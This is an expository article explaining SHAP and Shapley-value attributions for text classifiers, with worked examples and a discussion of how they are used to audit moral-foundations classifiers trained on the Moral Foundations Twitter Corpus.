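# SHAP Attributions for Text Classifiers and Their Use in Auditing Moral Classifiers

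## Moral text classifiers and what an audit asks of them

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining individual outputs of a machine-learning model. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published it in 2017. It gives each input feature a positive or negative number for its contribution to the output. In a text classifier, the features are words or pieces of words, so the explanation of a classified sentence is a number for each word or piece. Researchers collect these numbers over many texts to find out what a classifier has learned from its training data.

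A moral classifier is a model that assigns moral labels, such as care or betrayal, to a text. Social scientists use such models on collections too large for human readers, for example to relate moral language in tweets to violent protest or to charitable donations. The resulting statistics are misleading if the classifier marks posts as betrayal because they name a certain city, rather than because they accuse someone of betrayal. A classifier with this fault may still score well on tests.

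### Five foundations, ten labels

Most moral classifiers take their labels from Moral Foundations Theory, a taxonomy of moral intuitions that goes back to the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph. It has five foundations, each with a virtue that people feel they ought to honour and a vice that they condemn. Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, turned the ten poles into ten labels for tweets:

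| Foundation | Virtue label | Vice label | What the labels cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | care | harm | looking after others; hurting them |
| Fairness | fairness | cheating | equality and fair treatment; exploiting others |
| Loyalty | loyalty | betrayal | putting one's own group first; abandoning it |
| Authority | authority | subversion | respect for authority and tradition; undermining them |
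| Purity | purity | degradation | keeping the body or sacred things clean; contaminating them |

An eleventh label, nonmoral, covers tweets without moral content. Hoover and colleagues kept virtue and vice apart because one often occurs without the other. A tweet about someone hurting a child, for example, may not express any wish to care for the child. Many later classifiers merge each pair, which leaves five labels, with purity usually renamed sanctity. In a five-label model, "loyal" and "traitor" can therefore both get positive word scores for the same label, whereas a ten-label model has separate labels for loyalty and betrayal.

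### The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus

The corpus contains 35,108 tweets from seven topics, which the literature calls domains: All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests after Freddie Gray died in police custody, the 2016 US presidential election, hate speech and offensive language, Hurricane Sandy, and #MeToo. Thirteen undergraduates at the University of Southern California labelled the tweets after repeated training sessions. Ten placed themselves on the liberal side of the political scale. At least three annotators labelled each tweet, and eight labelled one #MeToo tweet.

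A label counts as present if at least half of a tweet's annotators chose it. Hoover and colleagues call this a majority vote, though with four annotators two are enough. Such ties are common. In the election domain, where most tweets had four annotators, 61% of the positive labels that came from an even number of annotators were ties. Agreement was also modest. For betrayal, Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from .06 among the All Lives Matter tweets to .36 among the Black Lives Matter tweets. Kappa is low when a label is rare, and a version that adjusts for this lies between .65 and .90 for betrayal. Still, *Large Language Models meet moral values* (Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2025) argues that low agreement weakens human labels as a standard for testing models, and the same problem affects an audit. Where annotators split two against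 two on betrayal, it is not clear whether a word that pushed the classifier towards that label was a right or wrong reason for it.

Moral tweets are scarce even in these domains, so the corpus is not a random sample. For each domain, Hoover and colleagues scored tweets by their similarity in meaning to seed words for the ten virtues and vices. They took the 500 highest-scoring tweets for each virtue and vice, and added 500 tweets with scores near zero. The corpus therefore probably contains more conventional moral vocabulary than Twitter at large, and a classifier trained on it is likely to rely on such words.

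The labels are also very unevenly distributed. In the hate-speech domain, 4,452 of 4,961 tweets (90%) are nonmoral, while ten are labeled fairness and six purity. Among the Black Lives Matter tweets, 30% are nonmoral. A model that labeled every hate-speech tweet "nonmoral" would be 90% accurate without detecting any moral content. Researchers therefore report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds). The neural network that Hoover and colleagues trained as a baseline reached an F1 of .88 for the fairness foundation on the Black Lives Matter tweets, but only .02 on the hate-speech tweets.

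### How a language model becomes a moral classifier

That baseline was of an older type. Most moral classifiers now start from a pretrained transformer, a neural network already trained on a large amount of general text. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the usual example. Fine-tuning trains the network further on labelled texts until it gives useful scores for the labels.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, keeping a common word whole and breaking a rare word into several pieces. The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of 768 numbers in the basic version of BERT, and passes the vectors through twelve layers. In each layer, attention computes a weight for every pair of tokens, and each token's new vector is a weighted mixture of information from all of them. By the last layer, "sold" has a different vector in "sold out his city" than in "sold out of umbrellas".

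BERT also puts a special token at the start of every text, whose final vector *h* serves as a summary of the whole. A small output layer turns *h* into one number per label:

*z*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ

Here *w*ₖ and *b*ₖ are weights that the model learns for label *k*. The label score *z*ₖ is in log odds, and the logistic function turns it into a probability, *p*ₖ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*ₖ)). Every label gets its own probability, so one tweet can count as both harm and cheating. The tweet receives the labels whose probabilities pass a threshold, often .5. It must be clear whether an explanation refers to log odds or probability, because a word that adds 2 to the log odds raises the probability from .50 to .88 in one text and from .88 to .98 in another.

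How a classifier is trained limits what it can learn. Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024), in *MoralBERT*, fine-tuned BERT on posts from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook. They capped each text at 150 tokens and weighted labels in inverse proportion to their frequency in the training set. They also deleted hashtags and replaced user names with "@user". A model that never receives #AllLivesMatter cannot use the hashtag as a shortcut, so an auditor needs to know about such cleaning before testing for reliance on topic words. On a platform outside the training data, separate BERT models for each moral foundation outperformed a single BERT with five outputs by about 10% in F1 on average.

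A newer approach skips fine-tuning. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe the task to GPT-4o-mini in a prompt and ask for a 1 or a 0 for each foundation. Asking about all five at once worked much better than asking about them one by one, raising the F1 for authority on Reddit comments from .21 to .43. This seems to be because the foundations tend to occur together, since the one-by-one prompts improved by a similar amount once they included the model's answers for the other four. To get a label score, Chen and colleagues rescale the probabilities that the model gives to the output tokens 0 and 1. They could not do this for DeepSeek-V3, because its official interface did not fully support such probabilities. SHAP needs a number to divide among the words, and a yes or a no gives it much less information than a probability.

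### Accuracy inside and outside the training domain

MoVa and CHARM represent the current state of the art. MoVa, from Chen and colleagues, is a prompted GPT-4o-mini. *Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026) introduced CHARM, a fine-tuned Llama model with eight billion parameters. The table compares them with Mformer, a set of five fine-tuned transformers from *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Each cell gives the AUC and then the F1, as Fu and Rizoiu report them. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random text with the label higher than a random text without it, so .5 is chance level.

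| Classifier | Tweets | Reddit comments | News | Rules of thumb | Debate arguments | Vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHARM | .87 / .72 | .91 / .72 | .83 / .55 | .77 / .46 | .87 / .54 | .89 / .67 |
| MoVa | .77 / .57 | .80 / .48 | .68 / .37 | .76 / .52 | .87 / .49 | .96 / .69 |
| Mformer | .89 / .77 | .84 / .66 | .72 / .53 | .70 / .43 | .86 / .51 | .81 / .52 |

CHARM and Mformer were trained on examples from the sources in the first three columns but not the last three. MoVa had no moral training examples. On tweets the 2024 model still leads. On short rules of thumb about everyday conduct, its F1 drops from .77 to .43, and CHARM's from .72 to .46. Part of this drop comes from labels being rarer in the new texts, which lowers F1 even when a model ranks texts equally well. This seems to explain CHARM's much lower F1 on the debate arguments, where its AUC is the same as on tweets.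 Rarer labels don't seem to explain the whole drop on the rules of thumb, because AUC falls there too.

These figures need qualification. Nguyen and colleagues count a foundation as present if even one annotator chose it, so the Mformer result on tweets is not measured against majority-vote labels. There are only 132 vignettes, and when Fu and Rizoiu repeated the test of CHARM on them with five different data splits, the F1 averaged .54 instead of .67. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so the MoVa row probably understates what prompting can achieve.

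Bulla and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned models' large loss of accuracy to overfitting, meaning that the models adapt too closely to the particular texts in their training data. An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this explanation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 30,000 of the examples behind Mformer and tested it on five foundations in each of four new domains. In 12 of the 20 combinations, GPT-4o-mini did best with the prompt and no fine-tuning. The labelled data seem to teach the model patterns that hold only in their own sources. The main reason to examine which words a model relies on is that an accuracy table cannot identify these patterns.

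### Four questions for an audit

A classifier might give the invented tweet "The mayor sold out Baltimore" a betrayal probability of .81. An auditor may want to know which words moved this score. SHAP can address this question for a single text and label by assigning a contribution to each word, such as "sold", "out" and "Baltimore".

Auditors need to examine many texts to tell whether the classifier relies on topic or group words in general. The corpus gives them reason to suspect that it does. In the Baltimore domain, 621 of the 5,593 tweets (11%) are labelled betrayal, compared with 40 of the 4,424 All Lives Matter tweets (under 1%). In a training set that pools the two, any word typical of the Baltimore protests predicts betrayal to some extent, whatever else the tweet contains. Relying on words for groups of people could have worse consequences. Nguyen and colleagues found that a widely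 used moral dictionary lists "father" under authority and "mother" under care, so Reddit posts that mention a mother score higher for care. Their own classifier did not show this bias. Anyone can find such an entry by reading the dictionary, but a transformer has no word list to read, so auditors who add up SHAP values over a corpus are trying to construct one.

This reliance may not carry over to other domains. A city's name is of little use as a cue in tweets about a hurricane. Even a word that appears in two domains can differ in moral relevance between them, as Hoover and colleagues expect of the name "Freddie Gray" in Black Lives Matter and All Lives Matter tweets. *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (Liscio, Araque and colleagues, 2023) introduces Tomea, a method for comparing a classifier's moral vocabulary across the seven domains.

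The remaining question is whether the classifier relies on what people count as moral grounds. Most readers would point to "sold out" as the reason for labeling the tweet as betrayal, and some datasets record such judgments as rationales, the spans of text that annotators mark as the reason for a label. Stability across domains does not settle the question, because a classifier might treat the name of an ethnic group as a sign of harm in all seven domains even though hardly anyone would accept the name as a moral ground.

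### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model does, and plausible to the degree that it matches what people find convincing. Suppose that deleting "Baltimore" from the invented tweet lowers the betrayal probability from .81 to .30, while deleting "sold out" lowers it only to .79. An explanation that highlights "sold out" is plausible but unfaithful. The auditor needs the explanation that highlights "Baltimore", which is implausible but exposes the fault because it is faithful, at least by this simple test. Someone who judges explanations by whether they look sensible would choose the one that highlights "sold out" and pass the classifier.

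Fu and Rizoiu measured plausibility and faithfulness on tweets with human rationales. The words that CHARM selects as evidence overlap with the human spans at .62, where 1 is a perfect match, and deleting those words lowers the probability of the correct label by .25 on average. For a version without rationale training, the figures are .14 and .04. Both properties improved together, but Fu and Rizoiu had trained CHARM to give weight to the words that people marked. A classifier that learned from labels alone was not trained to favor those words, and its most faithful explanation may convince few readers.

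## The additive explanation model and the Shapley value

The simplest way to measure what a word contributes to a label score is to delete the word and run the classifier again. The answer depends on which other words are still in the text. Take the invented text "never betrayed friends", and suppose that a classifier gives it a betrayal probability of .30. A coalition is a subset of the words that stays in the text while the rest drop out. Three words make eight coalitions, and the table gives an invented betrayal probability for each:

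| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| none | .10 |
| never | .10 |
| betrayed | .60 |
| friends | .10 |
| never betrayed | .20 |
| never friends | .10 |
| betrayed friends | .80 |
| never betrayed friends | .30 |

Deleting "never" from the full text raises the score from .30 to .80, but deleting it from "never friends" doesn't change the score. "Betrayed" adds .50 to an empty text but only .20 to "never friends". SHAP gives each word a single number, so it has to combine the word's effects in different contexts.

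### The explanation model

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A unified approach to interpreting model predictions*, treat an explanation as a model in its own right, one simple enough to read, that stands in for the classifier on a single text. Its input is a row of switches, *z*′₁ to *z*′_M, one for each of the *M* words. A switch at 1 keeps the word and a switch at 0 removes it. A mapping *h*ₓ turns the switches back into something that the classifier can process, and with all switches at 1 it returns the original text *x*. The explanation model is a sum:

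*g*(*z*′) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ *z*′ᵢ

Here φ₀ is the base value, the label score of the text with every word removed, and φᵢ is the attribution of word *i*. The explanation model's score for a coalition is therefore the base value plus the attributions of the words in it.

In the example, *g* uses four numbers to describe eight scores, and no choice of the four fits them all, so we have to choose which errors to accept. If we match the scores for the empty text and the three single words exactly, the base value is .10 and the attributions are 0 for "never", .50 for "betrayed" and 0 for "friends". The full text then gets a score of .60, twice its actual score.

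Because *h*ₓ is specific to one text, the attributions are too. "Betrayed" may have a different attribution in another tweet, even with the same classifier.

### Six methods with the same form

Lundberg and Lee call every method with an explanation model of this form an additive feature attribution method. They found six in the earlier literature:

| Method | What a switch at 0 means | How the method gets the attributions |
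|---|---|---|
| LIME | a word's count is zero, or an image patch takes the average of its neighbours | linear regression on the scores of altered inputs |
| DeepLIFT | the input takes a reference value that the user chooses | rules that pass differences from the reference back through a neural network |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | the input takes the value zero | as DeepLIFT, with every reference activation at zero |
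| Shapley regression values | the model never had the feature, even in training | weighted average of differences between retrained models |
| Shapley sampling values | the feature takes values from the training data, and the scores are averaged | a random sample of the same differences, without retraining |
| Quantitative Input Influence | much as in Shapley sampling values | a nearly identical sampling scheme, developed independently |

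LIME fits the formula most directly. It produces altered copies of the input, collects the classifier's scores for them, and looks for the φ values that minimise the squared error of *g* plus a penalty for complexity. Copies closer to the input count more, and in the original version of LIME their weight falls off with distance along a bell curve (Pei, 2018, *Shapley, LIME and SHAP*). This procedure does not force the attributions to add up to the classifier's score.

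DeepLIFT requires its contributions to sum to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r*), the difference between the model's output for the input and for the reference *r*, so setting φ₀ to *f*(*r*) gives the additive form. Shapley regression values also have this form, but computing them requires training a separate model on every subset of the features. Twenty features would require more than a million models, which rules the method out for a fine-tuned transformer. Shapley sampling values use a single trained model and approximate the absence of a feature by averaging over training data.

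The common form is a fairly weak kind of unity because it doesn't determine the values of φ. LIME and DeepLIFT can give different values for the same prediction, as Lundberg and Lee point out. The Shapley value was also not new in this role. Pei traces the same definition of a feature's contribution to 2014 work by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko. The 2017 paper added an argument that the Shapley value is the right answer for the whole class of methods, which makes LIME and DeepLIFT approximations to it, whether good or bad.

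### Local accuracy, missingness and consistency

The argument starts from three properties that an attribution method should have. Their definitions use the value function *v*, where *v*(*S*) is the label score when only the words in coalition *S* remain.

**Local accuracy** requires the explanation to add up to the actual score of the full text:

*f*(*x*) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ

In the published version of the paper, Lundberg and Lee also fix φ₀ as the score with all switches off, so the three attributions in the example must sum to .30 − .10 = .20. In the reviews that the machine-learning conference NIPS released with *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), one referee wrote that this criterion "seems too restrictive". The example shows a drawback of the criterion, because the low score comes from "never" and "betrayed" together, but a method with local accuracy must still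 divide that joint effect among single words.

**Missingness** requires a feature that is absent from the original input to get an attribution of zero. If *x*′ is the row of switches for the original input, then

*x*′ᵢ = 0 implies φᵢ = 0

This condition matters for a medical record with a missing measurement. It never applies when the features are the words of the text being explained, because every switch starts at 1.

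**Consistency** concerns two models, *f* and *f*′, with value functions *v* and *v*′. If

*v*′(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*′(*S*) ≥ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)

for every coalition *S* without word *i*, then φᵢ for *f*′ must be at least as large as φᵢ for *f*. Suppose that retraining raises the score of "never betrayed friends" from .30 to .40 and leaves the other seven scores alone. "Betrayed" now adds .30 to "never friends" instead of .20, and as much as before to everything else. A consistent method may not lower its attribution.

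Consistency is the most important of the three properties for anyone who compares classifiers, as the Tomea study does across topics. Without it, one classifier could respond more strongly than another to "betrayed" in every context and still give the word a lower attribution. But a higher attribution does not prove a stronger response in every context, since a large increase in one coalition can outweigh decreases in others. Consistency also applies only to two models on the same text, so it does not cover comparisons of averages over different sets of tweets.

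### Theorem 1

According to Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper, exactly one additive explanation has all three properties, and its attributions are the Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley had introduced these in 1953 for a problem in game theory: several players earn a sum together, each possible team would have earned a known amount, and the players want a fair division. Here the words are the players and the label score is what they earn. The Shapley value of word *i* is

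φᵢ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions *S* without word *i*, and |*S*| is the number of words in *S*. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of the word, the change in the score when it joins the coalition. The first bracket is a weight, and its meaning is easier to see if we imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time. There are *M*! orders in which to do this. In |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! of them, the words of *S* come first, in some order, and word *i* comes next. The Shapley value is therefore the plain average of a word's marginal contribution over all orders.

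Pei also reads the weights as the probabilities of drawing each coalition at random. The draw first picks a size, with every size equally likely, and then picks a coalition of that size at random. In a 20-word tweet, the effect of adding a word to an empty text gets a weight of 1/20, the same as the effect of adding it to the other 19 words. Half of the total weight goes to coalitions of nine or fewer words, so much of the attribution describes how the classifier treats fragments that people would be unlikely to post.

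Averaging marginal contributions over orders satisfies these properties. Within any single order, the marginal contributions add up to the difference between the full score and the base value, because each step starts where the previous one ended. Any average over orders keeps that sum, which gives local accuracy. Consistency follows as well, because an average cannot fall if none of the marginal contributions in it falls. It is harder to show that no other attribution method satisfies the properties, and Lundberg and Lee rely for this on a uniqueness result that the economist Peyton Young proved in 1985.

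### The three-word example in full

Three words can be added to an empty text in six orders. Each row below shows one order and what each word contributes when it is added.

| Order | never | betrayed | friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| never, betrayed, friends | 0 | .10 | .10 |
| never, friends, betrayed | 0 | .20 | 0 |
| betrayed, never, friends | −.40 | .50 | .10 |
| betrayed, friends, never | −.50 | .50 | .20 |
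| friends, never, betrayed | 0 | .20 | 0 |
| friends, betrayed, never | −.50 | .70 | 0 |
| **Average** | **−.233** | **.367** | **.067** |

In the third row, for example, "betrayed" raises the score from .10 to .60, "never" lowers it to .20, and "friends" raises it to .30. The changes in every row sum to .20, and so do the averages.

The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For "never", it uses the word's marginal contribution to each of four coalitions: 0 for the empty text (weight 1/3), −.40 for "betrayed" (weight 1/6), 0 for "friends" (weight 1/6), and −.50 for "betrayed friends" (weight 1/3). The weighted sum is −.40/6 − .50/3 = −.233.

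The signs look right, since "betrayed" pushes the classifier towards the label and "never" pushes it away. But the −.233 for "never" is an average over contexts in which the word contributes 0, −.40 or −.50, and it matches none of them. "Friends" leaves the score at .10 on its own but adds .10 or .20 once "betrayed" is present, so its attribution is positive. An auditor who saw only the averages could not distinguish this classifier from one that responds slightly to "friends" in every context.

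The explanation model approximates the classifier poorly here. It gives "betrayed" alone .467 instead of .60, and "betrayed friends" .533 instead of .80. It gives "never" alone −.133, which is not a possible probability. It is exact for the empty text and the full text, which is all that local accuracy requires.

The attributions also depend on whether the scores are probabilities or log odds. If we convert the same eight scores to log odds before averaging, the attributions are −1.04 for "never", 2.05 for "betrayed" and .34 for "friends". They sum to 1.35, the difference in log odds between the full and the empty text. "Never" cancels 64% of the contribution of "betrayed" in probabilities, but only 51% in log odds.

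### Two errors in the printed theorem

Two of the three conditions in Young's uniqueness result correspond to local accuracy and consistency. The third, symmetry, requires that two players get the same amount if they make the same difference to every coalition that contains neither. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016), a workshop paper that preceded SHAP, listed symmetry as a requirement. Their 2017 paper dropped it, calling it redundant and referring to a proof in the supplement.

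Two later authors found that the proof fails. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, Van Batenburg's 2025 bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a counterexample. The method in it removes features in one fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop in the score. This method has local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Suppose a model with two features scores 0 when both are absent, 1 when only one is present, and 3 when both are present. The features play identical roles, but the first one removed gets 2 and the second gets 1. Van Batenburg locates the mistake just before Equation 9 of the supplement, where Lundberg and Lee swap two features in a way that already assumes symmetry.

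In *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, Fisher locates the error in the same place and concludes more generally that any weighted average over the orders satisfies the printed conditions, as long as the weights are not negative and sum to 1. For "never betrayed friends", putting all the weight on the reading order gives attributions of 0 for "never", .10 for "betrayed" and .10 for "friends", as in the first row of the table. Putting all the weight on the reverse order gives −.50, .70 and 0. Both sets add up to .20 and come from consistent methods, but the first attributes no effect to the negation.

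A smaller fault is that the printed formula combines the weights for coalitions without word *i* with differences for coalitions that include it, so the weight for the full text contains the factorial of −1, which is undefined. In van Batenburg's example with two features present and one missing, the contributions sum to 1, but local accuracy requires 2. Fisher reports that Lundberg and Lee list the error in their errata. The formula above is the correct version.

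Van Batenburg corrects both errors by proving that the Shapley value is the only explanation with local accuracy, missingness, consistency and symmetry, provided that consistency and symmetry apply only to features present in the input. Symmetry needs this restriction because otherwise an absent feature, which must get zero, could force a present one to get zero too. Lee's course slides (2022) again include symmetry among the axioms.

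The practical result therefore still holds, but it now depends on a condition that one can reasonably question, and Fisher does so for cases where the order of the evidence has a meaning. Doctors usually examine a painful arm before they X-ray it. The examination can change the diagnosis a great deal at that point, but it might change nothing if the X-ray came first, so giving the two orders equal weight understates what the examination is worth in practice. Words also have a natural order, but this seems a poor reason to depart from equal weights for a classifier built on BERT, because attention relates all the tokens to each other at once and the model does not compute its score word by word. The case is less clear for a model such as Llama, which conditions each token only on those before it.

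### The experiments of 2017

Lundberg and Lee supported the theorem with three kinds of experiment. None of them involved a text classifier.

Lundberg and Lee's first experiment tested how many model runs are needed to estimate Shapley values accurately. They explained one input to each of two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used only three of 100. For one feature in each tree, they compared the true Shapley value with estimates from LIME, Shapley sampling and Kernel SHAP, their own estimator based on linear regression. They repeated every estimate 200 times at each number of model runs and plotted the 10th and 90th percentiles. Kernel SHAP came close to the true value with fewer runs than Shapley sampling, and one of the NIPS referees considered its much lower variance a significant contribution. LIME settled on clearly different values, but this is weak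 evidence against it because it does not try to estimate the Shapley value.

For the second, they asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to divide credit under simple rules. In one task, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had only fever or only cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if the patient had neither. Thirty people explained a score of 2, for which the Shapley value of each symptom is 1. In the other task, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned $1 for each correct answer by the best man, for a total of $5. Fifty-two people divided the money, for which the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Lundberg and Lee compared the most common human answer with the attributions and found much stronger agreement with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. They did not report how many people gave that answer.

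One referee objected that the cases were "chosen to favor SHAP", and the published paper kept them. The sickness task is an especially easy test because fever and cough have the same role and the score to divide is 2. Any method that treats equal features equally and whose attributions add up to the score must give 1 to each. The profit task is more informative, since an obvious alternative would give the whole $5 to the best man.

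The same referee described a case in which SHAP values could differ from intuition. A unit in an image network outputs 0 unless the image matches a pattern well enough. It outputs 0 for an image of random noise, and most people would say that no pixel mattered, but SHAP may still give positive values to pixels that happen to fit the pattern and negative values to the others. Similarly, when a moral classifier's output for a tweet equals its base value, the tweet's words can still have sizeable attributions that cancel out, and all of them go into a word list compiled from many tweets.

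The participants in both tasks also knew the rule they were explaining, but an annotator who marks the words that make a tweet a case of betrayal knows nothing about the classifier. Agreement between SHAP and the annotator would therefore show only that SHAP's attributions are plausible.

The third experiment came closer to testing faithfulness. Lundberg and Lee used a convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits and tried to turn an 8 into a 3 by masking 20% of the pixels, chosen according to each method's attributions. They measured the change in log odds over 20 random images, and the methods that came closer to the Shapley value produced larger changes. The preprint left LIME out of this test. After a referee asked why, Lundberg and Lee adapted LIME to single pixels and ran both LIME and SHAP with 50,000 samples. Only this experiment of the three checked attributions against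 the behaviour of a trained neural network, though twenty images and one network provide limited evidence.

### One answer for each value function

Lundberg and Lee's Theorem 1 holds "for a given simplified input mapping", and the calculation above likewise took its eight scores as given. A real classifier directly provides only the score of the full text. The other seven depend on what it means for a word to be absent, and a transformer trained on complete sentences has no built-in definition of absence. Pei therefore divides the case for SHAP into two largely unrelated parts: the good properties of the Shapley value, which the axioms concern, and the choice of the value function. Pei found the 2017 paper's options for the value function intuitive but wanted a more concrete justification for them.

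Lundberg and Lee give three options for *v*(*S*). The first is the model's average output over inputs that share the features in *S* with the text being explained. Because this is hard to compute, the second simplifies it by treating the features as independent, and the third also treats the model as linear. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the first two give the same Shapley values only if the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not.

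The method of removing words can change the results of an audit. Suppose that another method leaves seven of the eight scores as they were but raises the score for "never friends" from .10 to .40, perhaps because it leaves a gap between the two words that the classifier associates with hostility. The classifier and its score for the full text are unchanged, but the attribution of "betrayed" drops from .367 to .267, that of "friends" rises from .067 to .117, and that of "never" moves from −.233 to −.183. Both sets of attributions are Shapley values and satisfy every condition of the corrected theorem.

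## What it means to remove a word from a text

To score "friends" on its own in "never betrayed friends", we have to either replace the other two words or delete them, and the value function specifies how.

### Three value functions

Sarpong and Commey distinguish three common value functions. In the formulas below, *x* is the text to explain and *X* is a random text from the data. The subscript *s* marks the kept words, and *r* marks the removed words.

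The conditional value function averages the classifier's scores over all texts that contain the kept words:

*v*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*X*) | *X*ₛ = *x*ₛ ]

The marginal value function keeps the same words but fills the other places from random texts, whether or not the result makes sense:

*v*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*x*ₛ, *X*ᵣ) ]

The single-reference value function fills those places with fixed content *m*, such as a mask token, which leaves nothing to average:

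*v*(*S*) = *f*(*x*ₛ, *m*ᵣ)

Suppose a classifier gives a betrayal probability of .80 to every tweet with the word "betrayed" and .10 to every other tweet. In a collection of 100 tweets, 20 contain "Baltimore", and ten of those also contain "betrayed". Ten of the other 80 tweets contain "betrayed". The tweet to explain contains both words, and the reference is a tweet with neither.

| Value function | Neither word | "Baltimore" only | "betrayed" only | Both | Attribution of "Baltimore" | Attribution of "betrayed" |
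|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | .24 | .45 | .80 | .80 | .105 | .455 |
| Marginal | .24 | .24 | .80 | .80 | 0 | .56 |
| Single reference | .10 | .10 | .80 | .80 | 0 | .70 |

The conditional score for "Baltimore" alone is the average over the 20 Baltimore tweets, half of which score .80. The marginal score is the average over all 100 tweets, regardless of the link between the two words. Conditional values give "Baltimore" almost a fifth of the total credit, even though this classifier does not use the word.

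Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the conditional value function, which is very hard to estimate directly from tweets because most coalitions of a 20-word tweet occur in no other tweet. They simplify it by assuming independent features, which leads to marginal values, and then a linear model, which leads to a single average input. Words, unlike ages or incomes, have no average, so text tools replace the removed words with a fixed token or string and compute single-reference values. These are Shapley values, but because the replacement is not an average, they would not match the 2017 definition even if both assumptions held.

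### Conditional or marginal values

The main objection to marginal values is that they can mislead when features depend on each other. *shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for conditional values, says this happens partly because the model has to score implausible combinations absent from its training data. Words depend on each other heavily. If we fill the gap in "never betrayed friends" from another tweet, we may get "never umbrellas friends", and the score of such a string is a poor guide to how the classifier treats real tweets. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) also favours the conditional distribution, because it gives the explanations a meaning in information theory.

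The main objection to conditional values, listed in the table, is that they give credit to features the model does not use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* with health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, and its marginal value was zero. Its conditional value was not zero, because it correlates with the inputs. Adding it to the explanation also lowered the attributions of the other features.

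Chen, Janizek and colleagues consider each value function right for a different question. In one experiment, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, then changed each applicant's features to the average value, starting with the feature that had the highest attribution. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the features by marginal values than by conditional values. In another, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes and ranked the genes by their attributions in a trained model. Ranking by conditional values identified more of the 40, because a gene can be informative about the response even if the model gave its weight to a correlated gene. They describe marginal values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data". Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, disagrees, arguing on causal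 grounds that the conditional approach is unsound and marginal values are preferable.

An auditor of a moral classifier wants to know what the classifier does with its input, so marginal values fit the question better. With conditional values, an auditor could report that the classifier relies on "Baltimore" when it does not. Chen, Janizek and colleagues point out one use for conditional values, which is to detect a model that depends on an excluded feature through its correlates. MoralBERT, for example, never receives hashtags, but other words in a tweet may indicate which hashtag it had. They acknowledge that simple correlations can also reveal such dependence.

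However, the loan experiment supports marginal values for text less strongly than it appears to. In a logistic regression, a given change in one feature shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the other features are, so implausible combinations do no harm. In a transformer, the effect of changing one word can depend on the others, and the score for a broken sentence may be unlike the score for any intact one. The objection that the inputs are implausible is therefore much more serious for text, and it applies to single-reference values as well.

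### Ways to remove a word

The table lists the common methods and what the classifier receives when only "friends" stays in "never betrayed friends".

| Method | Input for "friends" alone | Similar input in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "friends" | ordinary words, but seldom such fragments |
| Mask token | two mask tokens, then "friends" | in BERT's pretraining, not in fine-tuning |
| Padding token | two padding tokens, then "friends" | only as filler that brings short texts to a common length |
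| Zero vector | two vectors of zeros, then the vector for "friends" | none |
| Attention mask | all three words, but no token can draw information from the first two | only for padding |
| Neutral string | "… friends" | ordinary punctuation |
| Sampled replacements | texts such as "my old friends", with their scores averaged | mostly ordinary text |

BERT saw many mask tokens in pretraining, where it learned to predict the words behind them, but fine-tuning on moral labels uses intact tweets. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, left the mask token out of their comparison for this reason. They tested the padding token and the token for unknown words, and found that such substitutions can make unimportant tokens look important. Their sentiment classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a positive probability of .979. Replacing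 the second comma with a padding token lowered this to .890, so the comma seemed to contribute .089.

Their own method asks BERT which words could stand in the gap and averages the classifier's scores over the candidates:

*v*(without word *i*) = Σ_w *p*(*w* | the other words) × *f*(the text with *w* in place *i*)

This estimates the conditional value function for one missing word. "Not" would lower the probability in the example to .457, but BERT gives it a likelihood of only .002 there, so it barely affects the average. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, and Kim and colleagues saved time by skipping candidates with a likelihood below 0.00001. Across 500 explanations, words people had tagged as neutral got an average attribution of .053 with this method and .175 with the padding method.

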